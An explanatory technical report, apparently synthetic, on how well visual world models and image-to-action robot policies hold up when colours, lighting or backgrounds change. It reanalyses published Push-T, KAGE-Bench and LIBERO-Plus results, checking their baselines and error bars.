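# Zero-shot robustness of visual world models and control policies to changes in colour, lighting and background

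## What are visual world models and control policies, and what is an appearance shift?

Visual control is the part of robotics and machine learning that deals with acting on camera images. A robot arm over a table and a simulated dot that pushes shapes around a screen both must turn pixels into movements. Engineers can write one program to locate the objects and another to plan the motion, but many systems now learn to map pixels to movements by adjusting the weights of a neural network to fit thousands of recorded episodes. Those episodes have particular colours, lighting and backgrounds. This report is about what happens when these change while the task stays the same.

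A *policy* is a learned function that takes an observation, such as a camera frame, and outputs an action, then repeats this with the next observation. The simplest way to train one is imitation. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) use a standard version as a baseline in *LeWorldModel*. The network receives the current image and an image of the desired outcome, and is trained to match the action an expert took in that situation. Reinforcement learning trains the same kind of function by rewarding success. Either way, the network does no searching once training ends. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) object to this in *DINO-WM* because such a policy must already contain a solution for every task and situation it will meet.

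A *world model* is a learned model that predicts how the situation will change after an action. A separate search procedure, the planner, chooses the actions. It proposes sequences of actions, runs each one through the model and picks the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal. (Some researchers use a world model only to train a policy and then set it aside, but here the term means a model used for planning.) A new goal requires only a new goal image, with no further training. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also flips the sign of the planner's objective, so that the planner uses the same model to steer away from a state instead of towards it. Planning takes more computation than running a policy, because each decision involves thousands of predictions, whereas a policy needs one pass through a network.

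### One planning step on Push-T

Much of this research uses Push-T, a small simulated task. Seen from above, a blue dot (the agent) moves over a white canvas and pushes a grey T-shaped block. A second T, the green anchor, is fixed on the canvas. It originally marked where the block had to go, and Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) still describe the task that way in *stable-worldmodel-v1*. In the version by Zhou and colleagues, a goal image shows where both the dot and the block must end up, and the green T "serves purely as a visual anchor for reference", so repainting it cannot change what counts as success.

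Zhou and colleagues built their training set of 18,500 samples for this task by replaying expert demonstrations with varying amounts of noise. For testing, *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), a software platform for comparing world models, takes the start and the goal from the same recorded trajectory, 25 simulator steps apart, and allows the system 50 steps to get from one to the other. Because the recorded trajectory reaches the goal, a failure can't be blamed on an unreachable goal. The success rate is the share of test episodes in which the system completes the task.

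With their settings, one planning step runs as follows.

1. The *encoder*, the network that turns an image into numbers, maps the current frame to a *latent state* z and the goal image to a latent state g. In LeWorldModel it condenses a frame of 224 by 224 pixels into one short vector, 192 numbers long before a final projection layer.
2. The planner draws 300 random action sequences from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Each sequence covers five steps of the model, and each model step bundles five simulator actions, so a sequence reaches 25 simulator steps ahead.
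3. The *predictor* f computes where each sequence would lead: ẑ₁ = f(z, a₀), then ẑ₂ = f(ẑ₁, a₁), and so on to ẑ₅. It produces no images along the way, and each prediction feeds the next.
4. The planner scores each sequence by the squared distance between the last predicted latent state and the goal, C = ‖ẑ₅ − g‖². Lower is better.
5. It keeps the 30 cheapest sequences, computes their mean and spread, and draws 300 new sequences from a Gaussian with that mean and spread. After 30 rounds, the mean of the final distribution is the plan.
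6. The agent carries out the plan, the camera delivers a new frame, and the loop starts again.

The process of drawing, scoring and redrawing action sequences is called the *cross-entropy method*. It is a crude search that takes a lot of computation. For a single plan, 30 rounds of 300 sequences make 9,000 imagined futures and 45,000 predictor steps. Much of its appeal is that it needs only a cost for each candidate from the model. Maes and colleagues note in the LeWorldModel paper that it may settle on a plan that is only decent, and that it works less well as the number of action variables grows.

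The outer loop, in which the agent plans a short sequence of actions, executes part of it and plans again from the new observation, is called *model predictive control*. Systems replan because small prediction errors accumulate over a long rollout, but how often they do so varies widely. In the *stable-worldmodel* set-up, the agent executes all 25 steps before it plans again, so a 50-step episode contains at most two plans. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) executes one bundle of actions at a time and replans up to 20 times. A bad first plan therefore does far more harm in *stable-worldmodel* than in *AdaJEPA*, which matters when comparing success rates across papers.

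The planning cost is the distance between two lists of numbers, and nothing in the loop measures where the block is. That distance reflects how much two arrangements of the dot and block differ only to the extent that the encoder places similar arrangements close together. Colour can affect the planner through the current frame and through the goal image.

### Three world models

DINO-WM, LeWorldModel and PLDM all follow the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), which learns by predicting future latent states without reconstructing pixels. A JEPA can collapse, meaning that the encoder maps every image to the same vector, so the predictions are always right but the model is useless. The three models differ mostly in how they prevent collapse.

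DINO-WM uses DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network pretrained on a large collection of images, as its encoder. DINOv2 represents each frame as a grid of feature vectors, one per small patch of the image. Its weights stay frozen and only the predictor learns from the recorded episodes, so the encoder cannot collapse.

LeWorldModel trains its encoder from scratch, together with the predictor, using only recorded frames and actions. Its loss is the squared error of the predicted next latent state plus a penalty, weighted by 0.1, that pushes the distribution of latent vectors towards a Gaussian. The vectors cannot match a Gaussian if the encoder gives the same output for every frame. The whole model has about 15 million parameters, small enough to train on a single graphics processor in a few hours.

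PLDM, short for Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model, also trains the encoder and predictor together, but uses more penalties to prevent collapse. The penalties encourage latent features to vary between examples and over time, to avoid duplicating one another, and to let a small network infer the action between two successive states. Sobal and colleagues write the objective with six terms, while the LeWorldModel paper uses seven.

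PLDM's original planner also differs. It sums the distance to the goal over every predicted step, whereas the cost function above uses only the last step. It searches by taking a weighted average of candidates, a method related to the cross-entropy method. The *stable-worldmodel* comparisons use the cross-entropy method by default, so "PLDM" in those tests refers to the trained model without its original planner.

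The encoders' training data is relevant to questions about colour. DINOv2 was trained on a broad range of images, while the encoders of LeWorldModel and PLDM, when trained on Push-T, learn only from Push-T frames.

### What counts as an appearance shift

An *appearance shift* is a change in how a scene looks (its colour, texture, lighting or background) that leaves the task, the geometry and the physics unchanged. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, a test suite built on a simple platform game, give the idea a precise form. They describe a control problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting without direct access to the true state of the world:

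M(ξ) = (S, A, P, r, Ω, O(ξ), ρ₀, γ)

S is the set of true states. In Push-T, a state consists of the dot's position and the block's position and angle. A is the set of actions, P gives the probability of each next state after an action, and r is the reward. Ω is the set of possible images, ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states, and γ is a factor that discounts later rewards. O is the rendering function, which determines the camera image from the true state s and a visual setting ξ.

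In this definition, ξ appears only in O. If the block turns from grey to red, the same push still moves it the same distance, and the same final position still counts as success. A visual shift can therefore affect the outcome only by changing which actions the system takes in a given state.

An appearance shift is a special case of the contextual decision process, in which a hidden "context" differs between episodes but stays fixed within each one. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) notes that a context may influence rewards, observations, transitions and starting states. In an appearance shift, it affects only observations.

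Let J(π; ξ) be the expected total reward of a policy π under visual setting ξ, and let J(π; D) be its average when ξ comes from a distribution D. The *generalisation gap* is training performance minus test performance:

Δ(π) = J(π; D_train) − J(π; D_test)

If the reward is one for a completed task and zero otherwise, with no discounting, J is the success rate. A system that succeeds in 90% of episodes in its training colours and 60% in new ones has a gap of 30 points. Cherepanov and colleagues state all this for policies that react to the current image, but it also applies to a planner if π stands for the encoder, predictor and search together. A planner's goal is itself an image, so a test has to specify whether that image shows the old colours or the new ones.

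The gap means little without the training and test success rates, because a policy that acts at random or fails everywhere also has a gap of about zero. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recommends using the gap to supplement test performance, not replace it, and adds that test conditions may be easier or harder than training conditions for unrelated reasons.

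On Push-T, start and goal positions can come from expert demonstrations or from random movements. If a test changes both the colours and the source of the positions, the difference in success rate combines both effects. Comparing against a *matched baseline*, which is the success rate on the same start and goal states without the appearance shift, isolates the effect of the colours.

Simulators make such comparisons possible by letting experimenters separately change properties of a scene, called *factors of variation*. Only some of these changes produce an appearance shift.

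| Change | Example on Push-T | What it alters | Appearance shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, texture, lighting, background | The grey block becomes red | Rendering | Yes |
| Shape or size | The T becomes a square | Rendering and transitions | No |
| Physics | The block slides with more friction | Transitions | No |
| Goal or instruction | A different goal image | Reward | No |
| Camera position | A view from one side | Rendering, including where objects appear in the image | No |
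| Attack | A pixel pattern computed to make this model fail | Rendering, chosen against the model | No |

Some of these distinctions are matters of convention, and papers disagree about where shape belongs. The *stable-worldmodel-v1* paper lists it among visual attributes, next to colour, while Wang and colleagues separate shape shifts from visual shifts. Separating them is better for measuring the effect of appearance alone, because changing an object's shape can also change the transitions. For example, a square block turns differently from a T when something pushes its corner.

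Moving the camera is harder to rule out. It passes the formal test because it changes only the rendering function, but it fails the plain-language definition because it changes the geometry of the image. Every object appears at different pixels, and "up" on the screen may no longer be "up" on the table. A system that ignores colour completely could still fail from a new angle. Blur and sensor noise, which Wang and colleagues group with recolouring, also pass the formal test, but they degrade the whole picture, while recolouring leaves every edge sharp.

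An attack differs from an appearance shift because the attacker searches for the image that does the most damage to one particular model, whereas a change such as a repainted wall doesn't depend on which model the robot runs. The result of an attack therefore measures the worst case, while the generalisation gap measures an average over D_test, and a system can do well on average but still do badly in the worst case.

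### What "zero-shot" permits

A *zero-shot* test evaluates a system in a condition absent from its training, with no further training in that condition. A test is not zero-shot if the system is first fine-tuned on a few episodes with new colours or given a warm-up period to adapt.

Under this rule, a system may still use its memory of earlier frames to work out what has changed, as long as its weights stay fixed, because the 2021 survey defines the problem for policies that may draw on the whole history of an episode. The system may also plan with the cross-entropy method, which adjusts actions but leaves the world model's parameters fixed. AdaJEPA does not meet the rule because it updates part of the encoder and the predictor after each executed bundle of actions. This is *test-time adaptation*, which means updating a trained model during use from the observations it receives.

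There is less agreement on how unfamiliar the test condition must be. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* uses training and test contexts that do not overlap but come from the same distribution. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) draws its test contexts from a separate distribution. Suppose a model has trained on many blues and greens. Turquoise and red are both zero-shot tests, but turquoise lies between the training colours and red lies outside them, so success on turquoise is little evidence that the model will handle red.

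Pretraining makes the meaning of "zero-shot" even less clear. DINO-WM's Push-T data may contain no red blocks, but the images used to train DINOv2 surely included red objects. For such a model, "zero-shot" can only mean that the colour is missing from the control data. The same papers also use the term in an older sense. In the full title of the DINO-WM paper, "zero-shot planning" refers to reaching new goals without demonstrations or rewards, not to handling new colours.

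### When colour is part of the task

All of this assumes that colour carries no information about what to do, which is often false. Whether a recolouring counts as an appearance shift therefore depends on the task as well as on what is recoloured. For example, a robot told to "push the red block" needs colour to tell which block to push. If someone swaps the colours of the red block and a blue one, the correct action changes. The reward then depends on ξ, so the swap is not an appearance shift. Repainting the table under the blocks is still an appearance shift, because the correct action stays the same.

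Push-T is closer to this boundary than it looks. No instruction mentions colour, but the movable block and the fixed anchor are both T-shaped, and Wang and colleagues suggest that their model relies on colour to tell them apart. Painting the anchor grey leaves the task formally unchanged but removes a cue that worked in every training frame. Painting the canvas the exact grey of the block still meets the definition of an appearance shift, since transitions and rewards stay the same, but the block disappears from the image and no encoder could recover its position from that frame alone.

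## How much does a colour change hurt a world model that plans?

Two papers on the *stable-worldmodel* platform measured the effect of colour changes on Push-T by recolouring one part of the scene at a time. Maes and colleagues tested only DINO-WM in February 2026, then added LeWorldModel and PLDM in May. Most scores in recoloured scenes are below 20%, and both papers conclude that these models have little zero-shot robustness. That conclusion holds up well for a recoloured canvas, but for the other colour changes it depends heavily on the choice of baseline, and the obvious baselines are poor.

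### How the tests worked

All three models were trained on the expert recordings that Zhou and colleagues released with DINO-WM. Each test used a recorded goal 25 steps away and a limit of 50 steps. Zhou and colleagues set no step limit in their evaluation, so a slow plan that succeeded there could fail here. The May tests used the planner settings described earlier, while the February tests used those of the original DINO-WM paper.

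The simulator determines success from the true state, not from the image. In a December 2025 copy of the code, stable-worldmodel's *Source code for stable_worldmodel.envs.pusht*, the positions of the dot and the block form one list of four coordinates, which must lie within 20 units of the goal on a canvas 512 units wide. The block's angle must also be within 20 degrees of the goal. The stable-worldmodel documentation for Push-T mentions only the block, not the dot. The calculation doesn't use the anchor.

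For each score, Maes and colleagues varied one factor and kept the others at their defaults. The platform can fix a colour or draw a new one at the start of each episode, and the colour doesn't change during the episode. Random draws pick the red, green and blue values independently from 0 to 255. The papers name no colours for these scores, so each score is probably an average over many random colours. Few of those would be close to the original white canvas, because only about 1% of random draws have all three values above 200.

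It also matters whether the goal image changes colour. If the canvas were red in the current frame and white in the goal, the planner's cost would include a colour difference that no action could remove. When the simulator generates a goal, the code applies the new colours before rendering the goal image, so the goal matches the current frame. The tests here took the goal from a recording, which has whatever colours the scene had at the time. The May paper mentions trajectories collected with the factors already changed, and the stable-worldmodel getting-started guide says users can replay a recording's exact configuration. The goal image was therefore very likely recoloured too, although neither paper confirms this for the colour scores. If so, the models failed even though the current frame and the goal had the same new colours.

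### The scores

These are the May results, as percentages of episodes. Maes and colleagues took the start and goal states from a random policy's trajectories, not from expert demonstrations.

| What changes colour | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20 |
| Anchor | 14 | 10 | 20 |
| Agent (the dot) | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Block | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Canvas | 6 | 6 | 10 |

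At face value, LeWorldModel loses between 29 and 45 points after a colour change and PLDM between 33 and 45, while DINO-WM loses at most 10. All three lose the most when the canvas is recoloured, which is unsurprising since it fills about 95% of the image. More surprisingly, LeWorldModel and PLDM both score lower with a recoloured dot than with a recoloured block, even though the dot has a radius of 15 units and covers roughly 0.3% of the image, about a ninth of the block's area.

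PLDM also scores much lower when the dot has a new colour (8%) than when it has a new shape (52%). This is odd because a new shape can change how the dot makes contact with the block, whereas a new colour has no physical effect. The gap is smaller for LeWorldModel, which scores 12% with a new colour and 26% with a new shape.

DINO-WM seems to be the robust model here, but it succeeds in only a fifth of episodes even without a change, so its success rate has little room to fall. It can still fall somewhat, and drops to 4% when the dot changes size. Other evidence also suggests that DINO-WM copes reasonably well with new appearances. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) compares it with object-centred models and reports that its success on a cube-moving task stays close to normal under every shift, though a random policy already succeeds in 48% of those episodes.

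### Why 94% is the wrong baseline

Read alone, the February paper makes the effect of colour changes on DINO-WM look much larger. Its results table lists the same four colour scores, 20%, 18%, 18% and 10%, beside a score of 94% for the unchanged scene, so DINO-WM appears to drop from 94% to 10% when the canvas changes colour.

However, the 94% comes from expert states. The May paper repeats DINO-WM's scores for all thirteen factors, identical to the last digit, and labels them as results on random-policy trajectories. They are almost certainly the same runs. On random-policy states with the original colours, the May paper puts DINO-WM at 20%. The apparent fall of 84 points therefore splits into two parts:

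- 94% to 20%, a loss of 74 points, when expert states give way to random-policy states
- 20% to 10%, a loss of 10 points, when the canvas changes colour

So the states account for 88% of the fall. They account for 74 of the 76 points lost for the block, and all 74 points lost for the anchor.

The February text reports a 12% success rate for DINO-WM on random-policy states, not 20%. Against that baseline, the colour effect disappears. Success is 2 percentage points lower when the canvas colour changes, and higher than in the unchanged scene for the other three colour changes. But over 50 episodes, 12% and 20% are 6 and 10 successes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither paper shows which figure is the better match for the colour scores.

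The same correction applies to LeWorldModel and PLDM, which score 94% and 78% on expert states in the May paper. LeWorldModel's 6% on a recoloured canvas is 88 points below its expert-state score, but about 43 of those points come from the change of states. For PLDM, the change of states accounts for 27 of the 72 points lost. Colour seems to matter far more for these two models than for DINO-WM, but the change of states still explains a large share of the fall.

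Poor performance on random-policy states is a serious weakness, because a robot will often find objects where no demonstrator left them. But the problem is handling unfamiliar arrangements, which even a model unaffected by colour changes could do badly.

### How much could be luck?

Neither paper gives error bars for these scores. In *Close Read*, an independent review of the May paper, Yang, a PhD student at Rice University, criticises the paper for leaving them out. Rough error bars are easy to calculate if you know the number of episodes.

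The scores indicate that each was measured over 50 episodes. All 39 scores for changed factors (thirteen factors, three models) are multiples of 2, and with 50 episodes each success is worth exactly 2 points. With 100 episodes, about half the scores should have been odd. With 25, they would all have been multiples of 4, which 6, 18 and 22 are not. The May paper also states that its comparisons on expert states used 50 trajectories, and the evaluation code, stable-worldmodel's *Source code for stable_worldmodel.world*, includes an example that runs 50 episodes for each type of variation.

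The top row of the table seems to mix two sample sizes. The 50.8% can't come from 50 episodes, but it fits 130 successes out of 256, the number of random-policy trajectories that Maes and colleagues used to analyse prediction error. DINO-WM's 20.0% fits 10 successes out of 50. It can't come from 256 episodes, because 51 successes would give 19.9% and 52 would give 20.3%.

If a model succeeds with probability p and n episodes are independent, the standard error of its score is

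SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and the standard error of a difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared errors. For LeWorldModel, 50.8% on 256 episodes has a standard error of 3.1 points and 6% on 50 episodes has one of 3.4. The difference of 44.8 points has a standard error of 4.6, so it is nearly ten standard errors wide. Even if the baseline had used only 50 episodes, it would be more than five. Luck in the choice of episodes can't explain a gap like that. The same goes for the smallest of LeWorldModel's colour losses, from 50.8% to 22%, which is over four standard errors.

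DINO-WM's fall from 20% to 10% is a drop from 10 successes to 5. The difference has a standard error of 7 points, so it is only 1.4 standard errors. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about a quarter of the time if colour had no effect. This is also the largest of four colour effects, and the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Pooling all four colours gives 33 successes in 200 episodes, or 16.5%, which is indistinguishable from 20%. DINO-WM may still be sensitive to colour, because reliably detecting a fall from 20% to 10% would take about 200 episodes in each condition.

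Differences between the colour changes are less certain than the overall drops in success. LeWorldModel and PLDM together succeed in 20 of 100 episodes with a recoloured block and 6 of 100 with a recoloured canvas, so recolouring the canvas is probably worse. LeWorldModel succeeds in 14% of episodes with a recoloured anchor and 12% with a recoloured dot, a difference of one episode in 50.

These error bars cover only the variation from the random choice of episodes. Two copies of the same model, trained from different random starting weights, might respond to colour differently, and the papers report no repeated training runs. That is a pity, because each planning experiment takes a few minutes on one graphics processor, according to the May paper.

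### Three changes that should have done nothing

The calculation for LeWorldModel assumes that the 50.8% success rate was measured on the same kind of start and goal states as the colour scores. Factors unrelated to colour give reason to doubt this.

One of the thirteen factors is the starting angle of the dot. The dot is a circle, so turning it should change neither the picture nor the physics, and in the December 2025 code the function that draws the circle ignores the angle. Yet when this factor is varied, PLDM scores 22% and LeWorldModel drops from 50.8% to 14%, a fall of about six standard errors with no apparent cause.

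Two other factors have no effect in that copy of the code. It never uses the anchor size setting, and it resets the T-shaped block to a fixed size whatever the user asks for. LeWorldModel scores 26% and 20% on these two factors, and PLDM scores 18% on both. If the experiments ran on code like this, the three factors are accidental controls, and they give a very different baseline.

| Model | Reported score with nothing changed | Three factors without effect, pooled | Canvas recoloured |
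|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 50.8% | 20% (30 of 150) | 6% |
| PLDM | 50.8% | 19% (29 of 150) | 6% |
| DINO-WM | 20% | 14% (21 of 150) | 10% |

A likely explanation is that the episodes behind the changed-factor scores began from different states than those behind the 50.8%. By default, this version of the simulator randomises the starting positions of the dot and the block, and the block's angle, at every reset. If a user specifies a factor to vary, the simulator varies that factor instead of the defaults. Random-policy trajectories recorded while varying only the dot's colour would then all begin from one fixed arrangement, while those behind the 50.8% would begin from many. The May paper describes the colour scores only as results on random-policy trajectories, which is compatible with this explanation.

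The code may have changed between December 2025 and the experiments, especially the May ones. A later version might handle both size settings properly and draw a mark on the dot to show its angle. So neither 20% nor 50.8% is established as the right baseline for LeWorldModel.

Repainting the canvas lowers LeWorldModel's score even against the lower baseline, from 20% to 6%. That fall of 14 points is about three standard errors, and PLDM's fall is nearly the same. LeWorldModel's fall could be anywhere from 14 to 45 points, depending on which baseline is right. The evidence for the other colour changes is weaker. Against the lower baseline, LeWorldModel's 12% with a recoloured dot and 14% with a recoloured anchor could be due to chance, and its 22% with a recoloured block is not a fall. PLDM's 8% with a recoloured dot still looks like a real loss, at a little over two standard errors. For DINO-WM,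 the difference between 10% and 14% is not evidence of an effect.

Recording and evaluating the unchanged scene in exactly the same way as the recoloured scenes, with the same starting arrangements, would show how much the colour change itself hurts planning.

### Which colours do the damage?

A sweep in the May paper gives better evidence that colour itself is harmful. Maes and colleagues measured LeWorldModel's success with canvas colours from around the colour wheel, which has white at the centre and stronger colours towards the rim. They compared one canvas colour with another, so the comparison doesn't depend on the 50.8% figure.

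Success stays high when the canvas is near white or shifts towards green, but collapses as it shifts towards stronger reds, blues and purples. A pale tint is therefore a much easier test than a saturated one, and an average over random colours, most of which are far from white, hides that difference.

Maes and colleagues think green is safe because the anchor is green, and that the model has learned particular contrasts between foreground and background "rather than the underlying task geometry". That is plausible, but the sweep alone can't confirm it. Some of the failure on blue might be ordinary camouflage, because a blue canvas partly hides the blue dot, which the planner needs to see, while a green canvas partly hides the anchor, which the task doesn't need. Red is a better test because nothing in the standard scene is red. LeWorldModel fails on a red canvas even though the dot, the block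 and the anchor all remain easy to see.

The May paper also tests visual clutter by covering parts of the image with solid squares at random positions. The models tolerate a few squares and then get worse quickly. Maes and colleagues describe the decline as quadratic, so doubling the number of squares roughly quadruples the loss in performance, and they find the same pattern in every model they tried. This is only partly an appearance shift as defined here, because a square can also land on the block and hide information that the planner needs. That becomes more likely as squares are added, so the decline reflects both distraction and missing information.

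### Would replanning help?

In these tests, the agent carries out all 25 steps of a plan before it plans again. Yang objects that this makes the results depend heavily on the accuracy of long predictions, and that a planner that replanned often might be much less brittle, or brittle in a different way.

The objection is fair, though replanning would not fix everything. A new frame corrects errors that have built up during a rollout. For example, if the model predicts that the block has moved 40 units and it has moved only 30, the new frame shows its actual position. But the canvas is still red in that frame, so if the encoder misplaces the block whenever the canvas is red, every new plan will start from the same kind of mistake. One could measure how much of the loss comes from each source by repeating the colour tests with a new plan after every few steps. Wang and colleagues do replan that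 often when they turn the block, the anchor and the dot red, but they are mainly interested in updating the model between plans.

Yang also objects that Maes and colleagues draw a general conclusion about world models but test robustness only on Push-T. Their platform supports many other tasks, and in their own results the rankings can change between tasks. On expert states, LeWorldModel beats DINO-WM on Push-T by 94% to 92%, but DINO-WM wins on the cube task by 86% to 72%. The effects of colour could easily differ between tasks too.

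### Prediction error is a poor warning sign

A robot can check its world model's predictions. If bad predictions were a sign of bad plans, a robot in a repainted room could notice that its model no longer worked and stop.

Maes and colleagues tested whether prediction error is related to planning success in LeWorldModel and PLDM. They ran 256 trajectories in each of four conditions, each further from the training data than the last: expert training data, held-out expert data, random-policy states, and random-policy states with every factor changed at once. They computed the mean squared error of the model's latent predictions for each trajectory and compared the errors for successful and failed plans.

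A trajectory's prediction error is a poor indicator of whether the plan worked. Error rises from one condition to the next, but within each condition the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlap, even in the most heavily altered scenes.

There is a simple reason why this can happen. The planner doesn't need accurate predictions, only a good ranking of its candidates. Suppose the predictor makes the same error e on every candidate, so that the true outcome zᵢ becomes zᵢ + e. The cost of candidate i is then

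‖zᵢ + e − g‖² = ‖zᵢ − g‖² + 2e·(zᵢ − g) + ‖e‖²

The last term is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect the choice, however large it is. The middle term affects the choice only if e points in a direction in which the candidates differ. A small error that shifts the predicted position of the block can therefore ruin the plan, even though a much larger one that shifts every prediction towards "redder" may do no harm. The mean squared error adds both kinds of error together.

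Maes and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs, not the size of the prediction error, are the main cause of planning failures, but the overlap supports only the narrower point that this error score is a poor predictor of success. As Yang notes, unfamiliar inputs also raise the error, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Errors in a few important directions may cause the failures but be concealed by an average over all directions.

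Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, measured the prediction errors of LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and a related model while holding the observed frames fixed and changing the input actions. Wrong actions raised the error in all three models, as they should. But colour changes also raised it, even when the simulated physical state stayed the same. A high error might therefore mean that the model predicted the effect of an action wrongly, or only that the scene's colours changed.

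The effect of colour isn't always in the same direction. Hristov and colleagues found that shifting the hue of a whole clip slightly lowered the average error of V-JEPA2, a large video model that also learns by predicting latent features. They also tried to use that family of models to detect physically impossible events, by setting an error threshold on one set of simulated clips and applying it to new ones. In the original colours, this method wrongly flagged about 69% of the clips in which nothing impossible had happened.

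## How much does it hurt a policy that maps images to actions?

A new colour can affect a policy only by changing the action it chooses for the current frame, because a policy makes no predictions and runs no search. The effect ranges from no loss to total failure. Cherepanov and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on a platform game, and in 13 of their 34 tests a single visual change cut the success rate by more than 90%. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested large robot policies, most of them extensively pretrained. Those policies lost between 3 and 72 percentage points after a change of lighting or background.

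### A platform game with one thing changed

In the KAGE-Bench game, a character runs to the right through a scrolling level. The policy receives one colour image of 128 by 128 pixels and decides whether to move left, move right or jump. It is a convolutional network, which scans the image for small local patterns, and it is trained with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy earns reward for covering new ground and is penalised for jumping, standing still and taking time. An episode ends when time runs out, and it counts as a success if the character has travelled at least 490 units.

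Each of the 34 tests pairs a training setting with a test setting that differs in one visual parameter, while the rules, physics and rewards stay the same. Cherepanov and colleagues trained ten networks for every pair, each from a different random seed. Their results therefore have matched baselines and repeated training runs, which the Push-T scores lack.

| What changes | Pairs | Success in training setting | Success in test setting | Share of success lost | Share of distance lost |
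|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters (hue, brightness, blur and so on) | 9 | 83% | 11% | 86.8% | 11.7% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 82% | 16% | 80.5% | 20.8% |
| Colour of the level layout | 1 | 86% | 32% | 62.8% | 4.0% |
| Background | 10 | 90% | 42% | 53.3% | 30.5% |
| Distracting objects | 6 | 81% | 56% | 30.9% | 4.0% |
| The character's appearance | 5 | 76% | 60% | 21.1% | 2.4% |

Losses here are relative to the original score. With filters, for example, success falls by 72 points from 83, a loss of about 87%. Relative losses make sense because some networks never learn the game. Many pairs have a training success of 90% with a standard error of 10 points, which is what nine perfect runs and one complete failure would give. A failed run adds nothing to either score, so it shrinks the gap in points but leaves the relative loss unchanged.

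I would not read much into the exact order of the rows, though.

Cherepanov and colleagues ran a pilot sweep, then picked pairs with a mix of severe and mild losses. The averages therefore depend on which pairs they picked, and the layout row comes from a single pair.

### Same test colours, different training

The individual background tests are more informative than their average.

| Background in training | Background in test | Success | Share lost |
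|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Purple | 90% to 7% | 92.2% |
| Black | Purple, lime and indigo | 90% to 1% | 98.9% |
| Red, green and blue | Purple, lime and indigo | 80% to 65% | 18.8% |
| One picture | Another picture | 94% to 85% | 9.6% |
| Three pictures | Another picture | 77% to 78% | None |

The second and third rows use the same test colours. Networks trained only on black failed almost every time, while those trained on three colours kept about four fifths of their success. None of the test colours appeared in training, but lime is close to green and indigo to blue, so this is a fairly easy test of new colours. A single picture may work well as a training background because it contains many colours and textures.

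Filters recolour the whole image, including the character and the ground. Rotating every hue by 180 degrees, which turns each colour into its opposite, cut success from 86% to 1%. Setting saturation to zero cut success from 100% to 2%, even though a grey image still shows where everything is.

The networks' success rate fell much less when the character's appearance changed. It fell by 14% when the character changed from a teal circle to a pink one, and by 21% when a skeleton replaced the circle. Other objects reduced success mainly when they resembled the character. Adding 27 different animated figures had no effect on networks that controlled a skeleton, but adding seven shapes identical to the player's teal circle cut success from 75% to 6%.

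### Nearly finishing the level

Success in this game is a strict measure. The best networks cover about 499 units in their training setting, only nine more than they need, so a character that falls 2% short of its usual distance fails the episode. In the grey images, the character still travelled 436 units on average, 89% of the way, and almost never finished. With random colour jitter, the average distance even rose slightly, from 407 to 421 units, while success fell from 80% to 7%. (The training average is low because about two of the ten runs seem to have failed in training.)

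Background changes reduce the distance travelled the most, and filters rank third. When the background switched from black to purple, the character covered 183 units instead of 453, so the policy had largely lost the ability to move through the level. With filters, the policy mostly kept that ability, but the character didn't cover the last stretch. The difference matters to an engineer because a slightly slow robot is a different problem from one that stops at the start.

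The scores also overstate success in new colours, because Cherepanov and colleagues tested each network repeatedly during training and kept its best result in each setting. Suppose three checks gave 60%, 90% and 95% success in the training colours, and 5%, 40% and 10% in the new ones. Their method would record 95% and 40%, although no single version of the network achieved both. Someone with access only to the training colours would probably choose the last version and get 10% in the new ones. Cherepanov and colleagues wanted to know how much of the gap a method could close in principle. The best result is reasonable for that purpose, but it understates the loss to expect after deployment.

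### Large robot policies

A *vision-language-action model* is a large pretrained policy that maps images and a written instruction to robot actions. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Many succeed in over 95% of episodes, but *HoloBrain-0 Technical Report* (2026) points out that LIBERO's training and testing conditions are nearly identical.

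Fei and colleagues took 40 LIBERO tasks and generated 2,000 altered versions for each of seven kinds of change. The lighting changes alter the colour and direction of the light, the highlights on objects, or whether there are shadows. The background changes put new textures on the walls or the work surface. Both are appearance shifts, unlike moving the main camera or starting the arm in a different pose, which are two of the other kinds.

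| Model | Unchanged | Lighting | Background | Camera | Starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 59.7 | 37.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 16.8 | 43.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all task groups | 97.6 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 |
| π₀ | 94.2 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 15.8 | 6.6 |
| π₀-FAST | 85.5 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 66.4 | 24.8 |
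| NORA | 87.9 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 4.0 | 41.1 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 0.3 | 30.2 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 4.3 | 50.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 58.3 | 36.7 |

Each altered score comes from 2,000 episodes, so its standard error is at most 1.1 points, and chance in the choice of episodes explains very little of the differences in this table. The drops vary widely between models. New lighting lowers OpenVLA's score by 72 points and OpenVLA-OFT's by 11, and a new background lowers WorldVLA's score by 65 points and OpenVLA-OFT's by only 5.

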